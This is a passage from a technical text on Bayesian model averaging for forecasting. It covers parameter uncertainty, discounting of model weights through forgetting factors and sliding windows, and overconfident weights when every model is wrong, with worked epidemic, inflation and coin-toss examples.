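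They tested two versions of the VAR, one using quarterly changes in consumption, investment, income and wages, and the other using their levels. The table shows how many log points the full distribution gained over the best-fit version, and the share of predictive variance that came from parameter uncertainty. The shares are averages over the 184 quarters, and each range covers the study's seven series.

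| Model | Parameters | Parameter share of variance | Gain, 1966–2011 | Gain, 1966–1984 | Gain, 1985–2007 | Gain, 2008–2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGE | 39 | 2–4% | 31.2 | 33.3 | −2.7 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic factor | 99 | 4–6% | 51.2 | 40.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| VAR in changes | over 230 | 8–10% | 143.0 | 143.7 | −7.9 | 7.2 |
| VAR in levels | over 230 | 12–14% | 159.5 | 154.1 | −6.3 | 11.7 |

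The VAR in changes lost 143 points over 184 quarters, which means that the full distribution gave the typical outcome about 2.2 times as much probability density. For the DSGE model, which has far fewer parameters to estimate, the improvement was about 18 per cent. Amisano and Geweke also conclude in their 2017 published version that full predictive distributions forecast substantially better.

Leaving out a tenth of the variance causes a large loss in score, most of which comes from a few extreme quarters. Suppose the full forecast for one series is normal with variance 1 and the best-fit forecast has variance 0.9. If the outcome falls in the centre, the best-fit forecast scores 0.05 log points higher. If the outcome is five standard deviations away, it scores 1.3 lower. The models in the study had many such misses, especially for interest rates in the 1970s and early 1980s, and each quarter's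 score covered seven series at once. Parameter uncertainty also matters more in unusual times, so its average share understates its importance in the quarters that determined the result.

Almost all of the gain from including parameter uncertainty came before 1985. In the calmer years from 1985 to 2007, the best-fit version did better for the DSGE model and both VARs. A likely explanation is that these models assume constant noise and their estimates of its size came partly from the volatile 1970s, which made their forecasts too wide for the calm period. Ignoring parameter uncertainty narrowed the forecasts and partly offset this error. This is a weak reason to ignore it, because a forecaster would have to know in advance that the calm would last. The largest improvement for any model was 7.9 points over the 23 years, far less than the same model lost by ignoring parameter uncertainty before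 1985.

Amisano and Geweke also split the variance for an equal-weight pool of the factor model, the DSGE model and the VAR in changes. Depending on the series, parameter uncertainty accounted for 5 to 6 per cent of the variance and disagreement between models for 4 to 7 per cent, so noise made up nearly all of the rest. Disagreement accounts for a much smaller share here than in the invented example, probably because quarterly economic data are noisy and all three models use the recent data.

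They report a second version, which raises the disagreement share to between 6 and 10 per cent. It treats the three models as a small sample from a wider range of models, so it corrects for small samples' tendency to understate variance. BMA makes no such correction because it treats the list of models as complete.

### When the spread is too wide or too narrow

The formula gives the spread of the combined forecast, which may differ from the size of its actual errors. For any outcome $y$,

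$$(m - y)^2 = \sum_k w_k (m_k - y)^2 - \sum_k w_k (m_k - m)^2.$$

The squared error of the combined mean equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement. If 115 cases occur in the example, both models miss by 15, so their average squared error is 225. The combined forecast misses by 6, so its squared error is 36. The difference of 189 is the models' disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a similar result for entire distributions under a family of accuracy measures called kernel scores.

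When models disagree, the combined forecast has a larger variance than the average model but a smaller squared error. If each model's variance already matches its own typical squared error, the combined variance will be too large by twice the average disagreement. Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each with variance 1. One model uses the exact value of the first part, another uses that of the second, and the third part is unpredictable. Each model's forecast variance is 2, which is correct. An equal-weight mixture has an average variance of 2.5, but the average squared error of its mean is 1.5.

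This doesn't happen if BMA's assumptions hold, meaning that one of the models generated the data and the weights are correct probabilities for which one it was. The disagreement part then reflects a real risk that the favoured model is wrong. In the three-part example, both models are partly right, and the mixture fails to combine their information.

Forecasts from individual models are often too narrow, so the extra width from mixing them helps. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives this as one explanation for the success of linear pools in practice. In their review of epidemic forecasting, Shandross and colleagues find that simple mixtures tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where individual models were more overconfident, a mixture that left out extreme values performed best. A forecaster can check the width by counting how often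 past outcomes fell inside the combined 95 per cent intervals.

All three parts of the variance describe only uncertainty within the set of listed models. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Forecasting with several macro models*, treat the possibility that every model is false as a separate source of uncertainty. In the two-model example, the combined probability of more than 200 cases is about one in two million. That figure is meaningful only if one of the two models is right, and a school outbreak, which neither model allows for, could easily make it irrelevant.

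### Forecasts several steps ahead

To forecast two weeks ahead, the forecaster runs each simulated epidemic forward day by day without new data. Each simulation should keep the same model and the same fixed parameters throughout. Choosing a new model every day would let the models' errors cancel and make forecasts of weekly totals too narrow. If the two models in the example predicted means of 100 and 130 on each of seven days, their disagreement would contribute a standard deviation of 96 to the weekly total. Choosing a new model every day would reduce this to 36.

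Quantities that change over time must also change along the forecast path. In Temfack and Wyse's Hawkes model, the logarithm of the reproduction number changes by a random step each day. Their prior for the standard deviation of that step is centred on 0.1. At that value, the reproduction number after 14 days has a 95 per cent range from about half to about twice its current value, so forecast intervals widen quickly.

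Temfack and Wyse hold the model weights fixed over the forecast horizon. This is correct under BMA because simulated outcomes contain no new evidence about the models. If the forecaster updated the weights along each path simulated from the mixture, each model's weight would rise on some paths and fall on others, but its average across paths would equal today's weight.

The weights come from one-step forecasts, which may be a poor guide to a model's accuracy further ahead. Suppose there are 100 cases today, growing by 2 per cent a day in one model and 5 per cent in the other. The models predict 102 and 105 cases for tomorrow, but 132 and 198 in two weeks. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 14, tomorrow's count will barely distinguish them. On average it favours the correct model by only about 0.02 log points, so a health agency may have to plan for two very different epidemics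 with the models weighted almost equally.

The ranking of the models can also reverse at longer horizons. Lavine, Lindon and West (2019), in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, simulated a series that depended on two variables, one with a fairly stable effect and one whose effect changed quickly. Under BMA, the highest-weighted model nearly always included the second variable, since its recent effect helped to predict the next observation. But its recent effect was a poor guide to its effect 25 steps later, and weights based on 25-step forecasts favoured models that left it out.

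To weight models for forecasts $h$ steps ahead, Lavine and colleagues replace the one-step densities with $h$-step densities:

$$w_{t,k}^{(h)} \;\propto\; w_{0,k} \prod_{s=0}^{t-h} p(y_{s+h} \mid y_1, \dots, y_s, M_k).$$

With $h = 1$ this is the usual BMA formula. In their applications they also discounted older forecasts when computing both these weights and the BMA weights used for comparison.

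In a test on monthly US inflation, consumption and ten-year bond yields, with forecasts from 1996 to 2016, weights based on 24-month forecasts gave better 24-month forecasts than BMA, which was more accurate at short horizons. The leading models under the two methods used different variables. For inflation, BMA favoured models with last month's value, while the 24-month weights favoured models with values from a year earlier. The same pattern appeared when four more series were added.

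A forecaster who needs forecasts at every horizon can score each model by its joint density for the whole path over the next 24 months. Lavine and colleagues divide the log of this density by 24, because each month falls within up to 24 overlapping paths and would otherwise be counted once for each. With weights based on this score, short-term accuracy was close to BMA's, and the improvement over BMA grew with the horizon.

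McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, take a similar view of a different combination method, which uses the models' forecasts as inputs to a regression. They accept that projecting a one-step combination forward is theoretically correct, but prefer to fit a separate combination for each horizon. When they did this for inflation four quarters ahead, the mean squared error was at least 10 per cent lower than for every individual model and every other combination they tried, including BMA. Some of that gain may arise because the regression can correct biases, which BMA weights cannot do.

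Weights for longer horizons also update more slowly. On day 21 of an outbreak, a 14-day forecast made after day 7 has no outcome yet, so only forecasts from the first week can inform the weights. Those forecasts overlap, and one unexpected event may spoil several of them. Multiplying their densities treats these related errors as independent and can make the weights too extreme. When the record is short, keeping the one-step weights and tracking each model's 14-day errors separately is safer. If the highest-weighted model consistently does worse than the others at 14 days, the agency has good reason to use different weights for its two-week forecast.

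## Deciding how much of the past should count

Ordinary BMA lets old forecasts influence the weights as much as recent ones. This works well when one model is best throughout the record, but the best model can change. Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, forecast US inflation with thousands of regressions using different predictors. For forecasts one quarter ahead, regressions that included the Treasury bill rate did well in the 1970s but abruptly lost their advantage around 1980. Those that included a survey of expected inflation did poorly at first but dominated after the mid-1980s.

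A forecaster who expects such changes can use a sliding window or a forgetting factor to give recent forecasts more influence on the weights. The weights then react faster, but they also respond more to chance.

### Why full-history weights react slowly

Suppose model A's log score exceeds model B's by 0.1 in each of 100 periods. With equal starting weights, the log odds in A's favour reach 100 × 0.1 = 10, so A's weight is $1/(1 + e^{-10})$ = 0.99995. If B's log score then exceeds A's by 0.1 per period, the log odds are still 5 after 50 periods, and A's weight is 0.993. The weights take 100 periods to become equal again, and would take 1,000 if A had scored higher for 1,000 periods.

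### Sliding windows and forgetting factors

A sliding window of length $W$ uses only the last $W$ incremental marginal likelihoods:

$$w_{t,k} \;\propto\; w_{0,k} \prod_{s=t-W+1}^{t} p(y_s \mid y_1, \dots, y_{s-1}, M_k).$$

Each model still learns its parameters from the whole record. Only the model weights ignore the older data.

A forgetting factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 discounts the past gradually. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, add one step to the usual recursion. Before each forecast, they raise the current weights to the power $\alpha$ and rescale them:

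$$\tilde{w}_{t,k} = \frac{w_{t-1,k}^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j} w_{t-1,j}^{\alpha}}, \qquad w_{t,k} = \frac{\tilde{w}_{t,k}\; p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_k)}{\sum_{j} \tilde{w}_{t,j}\; p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_j)}.$$

The forecaster uses $\tilde{w}_{t,k}$ to combine the forecasts of $y_t$. The first step makes the weights slightly more equal. With $\alpha$ = 0.95, for example, weights of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.89 and 0.11.

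If two models start with equal weights, repeating these steps gives log odds after $n$ periods of

$$\log\frac{w_{n,1}}{w_{n,2}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha^{\,n-t} \log\frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_1)}{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_2)}.$$

An outcome from $i$ periods ago counts $\alpha^i$ times as much as the latest one. Koop and Korobilis point out that in quarterly data, a forecast from five years ago counts about 80 per cent as much as the latest when $\alpha = 0.99$, but only about 35 per cent when $\alpha = 0.95$. As the history grows, the sum of the weights approaches $1/(1-\alpha)$, equivalent to 100 equally weighted periods for 0.99 and 20 for 0.95.

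The table applies both methods to the example. The second column gives A's weight after A has led by 0.1 for 100 periods. The third gives the number of periods B must then lead by 0.1 before A's weight falls to one half or below. The last column gives the chance that B, the worse model, has the larger weight after 100 periods if A's lead fluctuates, as real differences between models do. For this column, the differences are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5.

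| Past data used | A's weight | Periods until B catches up | Chance that B has more weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 0.99995 | 100 | 2% |
| Factor 0.99 | 0.998 | 49 | 3% |
| Factor 0.95 | 0.88 | 14 | 11% |
| Window of 10 | 0.73 | 5 | 26% |
| Window of 1 | 0.525 | 1 | 42% |

The second column shows the weights just after the last outcome. With a factor of 0.95, A's weight in the next forecast is 0.87, because the forecaster flattens the weights once more. This would barely change if A stayed ahead for longer. If A always leads by $d$, the log odds approach $d/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 here, so A's weight never rises above 0.88.

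Old forecasts lose their influence more abruptly with a window than with a forgetting factor. In the earlier five-period example, model A forecast badly in period 3 and well afterwards. Its final weight was 0.30 with the full history, and it would be 0.45 with a factor of 0.8. With a window of two periods, its weight would jump from 0.05 after period 4 to 0.86 after period 5, partly because A forecast well in period 5 but mostly because period 3 drops out of the window.

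A window of one period, which Temfack and Wyse use in their epidemic study, keeps the weights close to equal unless some models predicted the last outcome much better than others. When that happens, the weights change a lot, but only for one period. Model A's miss in period 3 would cut its weight to 0.03, and one ordinary forecast would then raise it to 0.65.

Discounting also reduces some of the distortions described earlier. A vague prior might lower a model's log marginal likelihood by 4.6 points in the first period. With a discount factor of 0.95, that penalty shrinks to less than 0.1 points after 75 periods. An error in a simulated incremental marginal likelihood fades at the same rate.

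Repeated flattening also gradually removes the influence of the prior model probabilities, which a forecaster may want to keep. In the earlier example of one Hawkes model and two similar SEIR models, it would move prior probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter towards one third each. Making $\tilde{w}_{t,k}$ proportional to $w_{t-1,k}^{\alpha}\, w_{0,k}^{1-\alpha}$ instead pulls the weights towards the chosen priors.

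### What the forecaster gives up

Under ordinary BMA, a weight of 0.88 is the probability that model A generated the whole record, assuming that one of the listed models did. Discounted weights do not have this meaning. Raftery and colleagues instead assume that the model governing the data changes from time to time. An exact calculation would need a probability for every possible switch between models and an average over $K^T$ sequences of models. They use the flattening step in place of this calculation, so each weight approximates the probability that its model applies now.

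Flattening or dropping old data breaks the cancellation that keeps BMA within log $K$ of the best single model, so that limit no longer holds in its original form. In the example with a constant lead of 0.1, a forecaster with a factor of 0.95 keeps giving about 13 per cent of the weight to the worse model and so loses about 0.012 log points per period relative to A. The total loss passes log 2, or 0.69, after about 22 periods and reaches about 13 points after 1,000.

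Discounting the weights also removes the ceiling, so the combination can beat every individual model if the best model changes over time and each one stays best long enough for the weights to adjust.

### Dynamic model averaging in practice

Raftery and colleagues developed dynamic model averaging for a cold rolling mill, which thins metal strip by pressing it between rollers. A gauge measured the strip only 24 samples after it left the rollers, so the operators needed to forecast its thickness in the meantime.

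The method has two forgetting factors. One applies to the model weights, and the other lets each regression's coefficients drift by increasing the uncertainty about them before every new observation. Raftery and colleagues set both to 0.99 and found that values from 0.97 to 0.995 gave similar results. They tested the method on 19,058 samples from one strip. During the unsettled start, a combination of 17 regressions had a mean squared error of 68.9, against 77.5 for the best of the three models already in use. Afterwards the errors were almost the same, at 20.6 and 20.7. They did not report results for ordinary BMA, so the improvement may be due more to the larger set of models than to forgetting.

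Their simulations show the drawback of forgetting more directly. In one, the same regression generated all 19,058 samples, yet it had the highest weight only 73 per cent of the time. The main competing regressions contained the true one as a special case, so giving them weight probably did little harm to the forecasts. In another simulation, the true regression changed at sample 12,000. The correct regression had the highest weight in 69 per cent of samples before the change and 65 per cent after it.

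Dynamic model averaging has since become popular in economics. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) lists applications to inflation, carbon prices, exchange rates, share returns and property prices.

Koop and Korobilis used 14 possible predictors of inflation, which gives 16,384 regressions. They made forecasts from 1970 to 2008 using the data available at each date, and scored them against the final revised inflation figures. The table shows total log scores for inflation as measured by the GDP deflator, a broad price index.

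| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BMA | −49.85 | −70.86 | −102.87 |
| Factor 0.99 for weights only | −46.74 | −68.10 | −93.25 |
| Both factors 0.99 | −45.58 | −64.38 | −86.84 |
| Both factors 0.95 | −59.02 | −69.69 | −84.92 |
| Highest-weighted model only, both factors 0.95 | −36.99 | −46.95 | −63.23 |

Mild forgetting helped at every horizon. Discounting only the weights raised the log score by about 3 points one quarter ahead, a modest gain over 39 years, and by nearly 10 points eight quarters ahead. Setting both factors to 0.95 made the one-quarter forecasts worse than those from ordinary BMA. Lowering only one factor to 0.95 gave a log score of −47.91 or −50.54, depending on which one.

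With strong forgetting, picking the highest-weighted regression each quarter worked much better than averaging, probably because there were 16,384 regressions. Flattening the weights moves a little weight to every poor regression, and across so many models these small amounts can add up to a large share. This is much less of a concern with two structurally different models.

### Combining several forgetting factors

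No single discount factor suits both calm periods and sudden changes. In *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, Bernaciak and Griffin (2022) propose combining several. They first run dynamic model averaging with each factor on a list, which produces one combined forecast per factor. They then score these forecasts, discount the scores with a second factor, and use the results to average the forecasts. They call the method loss discounting because it also works with performance measures other than the log score, such as investment returns.

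They tested it on 2,001 simulated observations whose average level jumped repeatedly between −1, 0 and 1. Each of 20 forecasters assumed a different fixed level between −2 and 2, so none was right throughout. The average log scores per period over ten runs were:

| Method | Average log score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary BMA | −4.34 |
| Dynamic model averaging, factor 1 | −0.80 |
| Dynamic model averaging, factor 0.95 | −0.70 |
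| Dynamic model averaging, factor 0.6 | −0.49 |
| Two layers, second factor 1 | −0.49 |
| Two layers, second factor 0.8 | −0.42 |

The second row is surprising, because a factor of 1 should give ordinary BMA. The difference probably comes from the constant 10⁻²⁰ that Bernaciak and Griffin add to each weight to keep it from reaching zero. This keeps every model within about 46 log points of the leading one, a gap that a model could close in a few periods after a jump in this simulation. Raftery and colleagues use a much larger constant, 0.001 divided by the number of models. A forecaster should report the constant along with the factor, since even a very small constant can change the results when the best model changes suddenly.

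The two-layer method with a second factor of 0.8 gained about 150 log points over the best single factor in the table. It used factors near 1 in stable periods and much lower ones around the jumps. But the simulation favored methods that forget quickly, because the jumps were large and frequent.

Bernaciak and Griffin also forecast monthly changes in nine exchange rates against the US dollar, using data from 1989 to 2020. With 2,048 models, the average log score was 21.91 for BMA, 22.22 for dynamic model averaging with a factor of 0.8, and 22.37 for the two-layer method with a second factor of 0.8. The scores are positive because the densities of small currency movements are large. Over the 242 months scored, the two-layer method gained about 111 log points over BMA. However, BMA also scored higher than the best single model, which averaged 21.78. Exact BMA can never do that, so the BMA weights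 used here may have included a similar constant.

Discounting made almost no difference in their third test, which used four models of US inflation. Over 100 quarters, BMA scored −2.97 in total, and dynamic model averaging scored between −2.40 and −3.11 depending on the discount factor. At times all four models missed in the same direction, which non-negative weights that sum to one cannot correct.

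### Weights that follow their own random process

Another approach treats the weights themselves as hidden quantities that drift over time. Hoogerheide, Kleijn and colleagues (2009), in *Forecast Accuracy and Economic Gains from Bayesian Model Averaging*, use a regression of the outcome on the models' forecasts:

$$y_t = w_{t,0} + \sum_{k} w_{t,k}\, \hat{y}_{t,k} + u_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

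Here $\hat{y}_{t,k}$ is a random draw from model $k$'s predictive distribution, $u_t$ is an error, and $\xi_t$ is a random step in the weights. A Kalman filter updates the weights after each outcome, and the procedure repeats this for many sets of draws. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not probabilities and the combination is not a linear pool. In a second version, which Hoogerheide and colleagues call robust, each weight changes only in some periods.

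Four models forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index. One was a regression on economic indicators, and another used only the season, following the saying "Sell in May and go away". The other two let the average return and its volatility change over time. The test covered 264 months from 1987 to 2008. A hypothetical investor used the forecasts to divide money between shares and risk-free bonds. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the investor's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

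| Method | Typical forecast error | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BMA | 4.500 | 0.108 |
| Fixed regression weights | 4.514 | 0.128 |
| Time-varying weights | 4.484 | 0.301 |
| Robust time-varying weights | 4.485 | 0.380 |

The time-varying weights reduced the typical error by less than half a per cent, and one individual model had a slightly lower error, 4.470. The much larger difference in Sharpe ratios is harder to interpret. The regression methods produce narrower predictive distributions than BMA, which led the investor to hold more shares. Fixed regression weights have the same effect but gave a ratio of only 0.128, so letting the weights change probably helped. The robust version was the only combination that sharply reduced its shareholdings when the market fell in 2001–2003 and 2007–2008, but with so few market falls in the test, this could easily be luck.

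For US GDP growth, BMA did best. Over 115 quarterly forecasts from 1980 to 2008, its typical error was 0.718 percentage points, compared with 0.757 for time-varying weights and 0.727 for the robust version. Its weights used all the forecasts after a short training period, so good results here did not require discounting the past.

In *Combining Predictive Densities using Bayesian Filtering with Applications to US Economics Data*, Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2011) require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They treat the weights as a hidden state and track them with a particle filter. The weights can depend on how well each model has forecast recently, and in another version the weights jump between regimes.

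In *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, Luo, Kang and Luo (2025) extend this method with what they call forward-looking signals. Their signal is diversity, which measures how much a model's forecasts differ from the other models' forecasts. Their extension tends to give more weight to a model that adds different information, and the strength of this effect is estimated from the data. The signal contains no future outcomes, so a forecaster can use it in real time.

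In a simulation where none of the candidate models was true, the new method gave high weights to the two best models, while the older one settled on a single candidate as if it were true. Luo and colleagues also report better forecasts than equal weights, BMA and the older method for monthly oil prices and for quarterly US inflation and GDP growth. They acknowledge that relying on diversity alone could reward a bad model for being different. Diversity is also less useful for comparing only two models, because both always have the same diversity if it is measured as the average distance from the other models' forecasts.

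### Setting the window or factor with past data only

A forecaster who tries several factors on the whole record and reports the best result is using hindsight. To avoid this, the forecaster can choose the factor again before each forecast:

1. Store every model's incremental marginal likelihoods.
2. For each factor on a list fixed in advance, run the weight recursion over the past data and record the density that the combined forecast gave to each outcome.
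3. Add the logarithms of these densities up to the latest outcome, and use the factor with the highest total for the next forecast.

The same steps work for window lengths and take little computing time because the models' own forecasts do not change. Tuning the factor for the coefficients takes longer, since each value requires new forecasts from every model. Koop and Korobilis note that trying $g$ values of each factor takes $g^2$ times as much work.

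A simpler option is to choose the factor on an initial stretch of data and then keep it. Bernaciak and Griffin did this with the first 250 observations of their simulation. For dynamic model averaging, they selected a factor of 0.5, which scored −0.50, almost the same as the −0.49 for 0.6. A fixed factor works less well if changes later become more or less frequent.

The forecaster can also average over the factors instead of choosing one, by treating the combined forecast from each factor as a model and applying ordinary BMA to these forecasts. This restores a limit on how far the log score can fall short. With $G$ factors and equal starting weights, the score is at most $\log G$ below that of the best factor. If the factors include 1, with no added constant, the score is also at most $\log G + \log K$ below that of the best single model. A factor of 0 gives equal weights, so including it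 limits the shortfall against the equal-weight pool to $\log G$. For two models and the factors 0, 0.8, 0.95, 0.99 and 1, these limits are 2.30 points against the best model and 1.61 against equal weights, however long the record. The limits no longer hold if the forecaster also discounts in this second layer, as Bernaciak and Griffin do in their best results.

Past scores are a weak guide to the right factor when the record is short or the models forecast about equally well. In the test with four inflation models, the best and worst factors differed by only 0.7 log points over 25 years of quarterly data. A health agency three weeks into an outbreak has to rely mainly on judgement about how quickly conditions may change. With daily data, a factor of 0.95 halves the influence of a forecast in about 14 days, and a factor of 0.99 in about 69. If the agency expects new restrictions or a new variant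 to change which model is better within weeks, 0.95 is a better starting point than 0.99. It can then check whether other plausible factors would change the forecast enough to affect its decisions.

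## Recognising when every model is wrong, and what to do

BMA assumes that one of the listed models generated the data and that the forecaster doesn't know which. The standard name for this situation is M-closed, where M is the set of models (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*). If the true process is not in the set and nobody can write it down, the problem is M-open. Most forecasting problems are M-open, since no real epidemic follows an SEIR model or a Hawkes process exactly.

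The weights sum to one whether or not any of the models is right, so a weight of 0.99 can mean that a model is very probably right, or only that it has been less wrong than the others.

### Where the weight goes when no model is right

If one model's log score exceeds another's by an average of $d$ per period, the odds in its favour grow roughly as $e^{dt}$. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to the model with the best long-run log score, even if every model is wrong.

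The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how wrong a forecast is, is the average number of log points per period that the forecast loses to one made with knowledge of the true process. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the outcomes are normal with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the right variance but means of 1 through 8. The model with mean 3 loses 0.08 points per observation and the one with mean 4 loses 0.18, so BMA eventually puts all the weight on the model with mean 3. A mixture of these two models with weights of about 0.6 and 0.4 would lose only about 0.01.

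Chance also makes the weights extreme. In this example, the difference in log score between the two best models averages 0.1 per observation but has a standard deviation of 1. After 100 observations, the log odds have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. Log odds of 4.6 give one model 99 times the weight of the other, so the worse model has a 7 per cent chance of outweighing the better one by more than that. Even if two models score equally well on average, the typical size of the log odds grows with the square root of the number of observations, and one model eventually gets nearly all the weight.

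Bayesian model averaging may not even favour the model that can come closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data whose noise varied and fitted regressions that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to progressively worse models with more variables.

### A fair coin and two wrong models

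Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give a simple example. A coin is fair, but one model assigns heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With equal starting weights, the odds after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses are

$$\frac{w_{0.6}}{w_{0.4}} = 1.5^{\,2h-n}.$$

| Heads in 400 tosses | Weight on the 0.6 model | BMA's probability of heads on the next toss |
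| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 203 | 0.919 | 0.584 |
| 206 | 0.992 | 0.598 |
| 210 | 0.9997 | 0.600 |

Both weights stay between 1 and 99 per cent only if the number of heads is between 195 and 205. A fair coin does this in about 42 per cent of runs, so in the other 58 per cent one model has more than 99 per cent of the weight. More data make this worse. Yang and Zhu calculate that both weights stay between 1 and 99 per cent in 27 per cent of runs of 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9 per cent of runs of a million.

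An even mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is the true value. With 206 heads in 400 tosses, the log score is −277.3 for the even mixture, −283.0 for the better model and −283.7 for BMA.

The problem remains if one model is slightly better. Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". They replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. The worse model still has more than 99 per cent of the weight in 14.8 per cent of runs after 1,000 tosses, and in more than 1 per cent of runs at every record length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

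This happens because the two models are wrong in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compare 0.4 with 0.42, the better model wins, as it should. Extreme weights also do little harm when the models make nearly the same forecasts. For example, one model of a balanced scale might assume a positive bias of unknown size, and another a negative bias of unknown size. With enough data, both estimate a bias close to zero, so their forecasts are nearly the same.

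### Overconfident weights in published studies

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why studies of evolutionary trees so often report probabilities near 100 per cent. In one of their simulations, the analysis wrongly assumed that all sites in a DNA sequence evolve at the same rate. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received more than 99 per cent of the probability in 16.6 per cent of the datasets.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in economics. In 2007, Smets and Wouters compared nine versions of their DSGE model. One received a probability of 0.99, but they continued their analysis with the base version, whose probability was 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original series, and recalculated the probabilities for each. One version exceeded 0.99 in only 35 per cent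 of these datasets, and five different versions did so at least once.

Oelrich and colleagues also worked out what makes the weights unstable in regressions. The log odds vary most between datasets when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in different ways, and when they underestimate the noise. Structurally different models are likely to meet the first two conditions.

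A simplified version of their result shows the size of the effect. Suppose two models' central forecasts always differ by $D$, and both models assume normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, while the true standard deviation is $\sigma_*$. After $n$ independent outcomes, the standard deviation of the log odds is

$$\sqrt{n} \times \frac{D}{\sigma} \times \frac{\sigma_*}{\sigma}.$$

If $D$ is half of $\sigma$ and the models have the right noise level, this is 5 after 100 outcomes. If two models are equally good on average, there is then a 36 per cent chance that one of them gets over 99 per cent of the weight. The chance rises to 65 per cent if the true noise is twice what the models assume.

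### How to check for trouble

The forecaster can run most of the following checks using the incremental marginal likelihoods already stored for the weights.

#### Near-certain weights when scores are close

Suppose model A's log score exceeds B's by an average of 0.05 over 100 periods, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total difference is 5, which gives A a weight of 0.993. But the standard error of this total is 0.5 × √100 = 5, so the lead is only one standard error from zero.

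A bootstrap accounts for this uncertainty. The forecaster draws 100 periods with replacement from the record, recalculates the weights, repeats this many times and averages the weights. In this example, A's average weight would be about 0.83. Yao and colleagues use a similar method, Pseudo-BMA+, to keep weights away from 0 and 1. When nearby periods have related scores, the forecaster should resample blocks of consecutive periods. This bootstrap is quick because it reuses the models' forecasts, but it misses some of the instability that Oelrich and colleagues found by recalculating the models' marginal likelihoods.

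#### Weights that depend on a few outcomes

The forecaster can list the periods with the largest differences in log score and recalculate the weights without them. In the earlier five-period example, model A ended with a weight of 0.30, but its weight would have been 0.94 without its bad forecast in period 3.

This doesn't justify deleting the period. If the data are correct, a very bad miss is evidence that the model's distribution is too narrow, and the best response is usually to give that model more noise or fatter tails. The check shows that the weights depend on how the models handle rare events, so they may be a poor guide to which model better describes ordinary days.

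#### Failed calibration tests

A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. The probability integral transform (PIT) tests this across the whole distribution. It is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If the forecast was normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 and the outcome was 115, the PIT value is 0.93.

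When the forecasts are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because one outcome in ten should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on. The forecaster plots them in a histogram:

- A U shape means that too many outcomes fall in the tails, so the forecasts are too narrow. If a normal forecast has half the correct standard deviation, 52 per cent of outcomes fall in the two outer tenths instead of 20 per cent.
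- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide.
- A slope means that the forecasts are too high or too low on average.

With 100 forecasts and ten bars, each bar should contain about 10 values, with a standard deviation of 3, so small bumps mean little. For one-step forecasts, the values should also show no pattern over time.

The PIT value needs an adjustment for counts because a single count can have a large probability. If the forecast is Poisson with mean 7 and 7 cases occur, the probability of 6 or fewer is 0.45 and that of 7 or fewer is 0.60, so the forecaster draws the PIT value at random between 0.45 and 0.60.

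A calibration test can show that every model is wrong because it compares each one with the data, whereas the weights only compare the models with each other. For example, suppose a coin gives 206 heads in 400 tosses, and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. BMA gives the 0.6 model more than 99 per cent of the weight. But that model predicts about 240 heads with a standard deviation of 9.8, so the result is 3.5 standard deviations too low. The result is also 4.7 standard deviations too high for the 0.4 model, so both models fail the test.

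Passing a calibration test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a forecast can be calibrated and still ignore useful information. A forecaster who every day gave the long-run frequency of rain as the probability of rain would pass.

#### A mixture that beats every model

If one of the models, A, had generated the data, a mixture would be unlikely to beat it by much. The ratio of the mixture's probability for the whole record to A's would then have an expected value of 1, because averaging the ratio over A's probabilities gives the sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the mixture finishes at least $c$ log points ahead of A is at most $e^{-c}$. This holds for any mixture whose weights were fixed in advance or calculated only from past outcomes.

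In the coin example, the even mixture finishes 5.7 points ahead of the better model. If either model were right, the probability of the mixture leading it by that much would be at most 0.3 per cent. In the five-period example, the equal-weight pool finishes only 0.95 points ahead of the better model, so the limit is 39 per cent and the lead is almost no evidence that both models are wrong.

### Optimal pools

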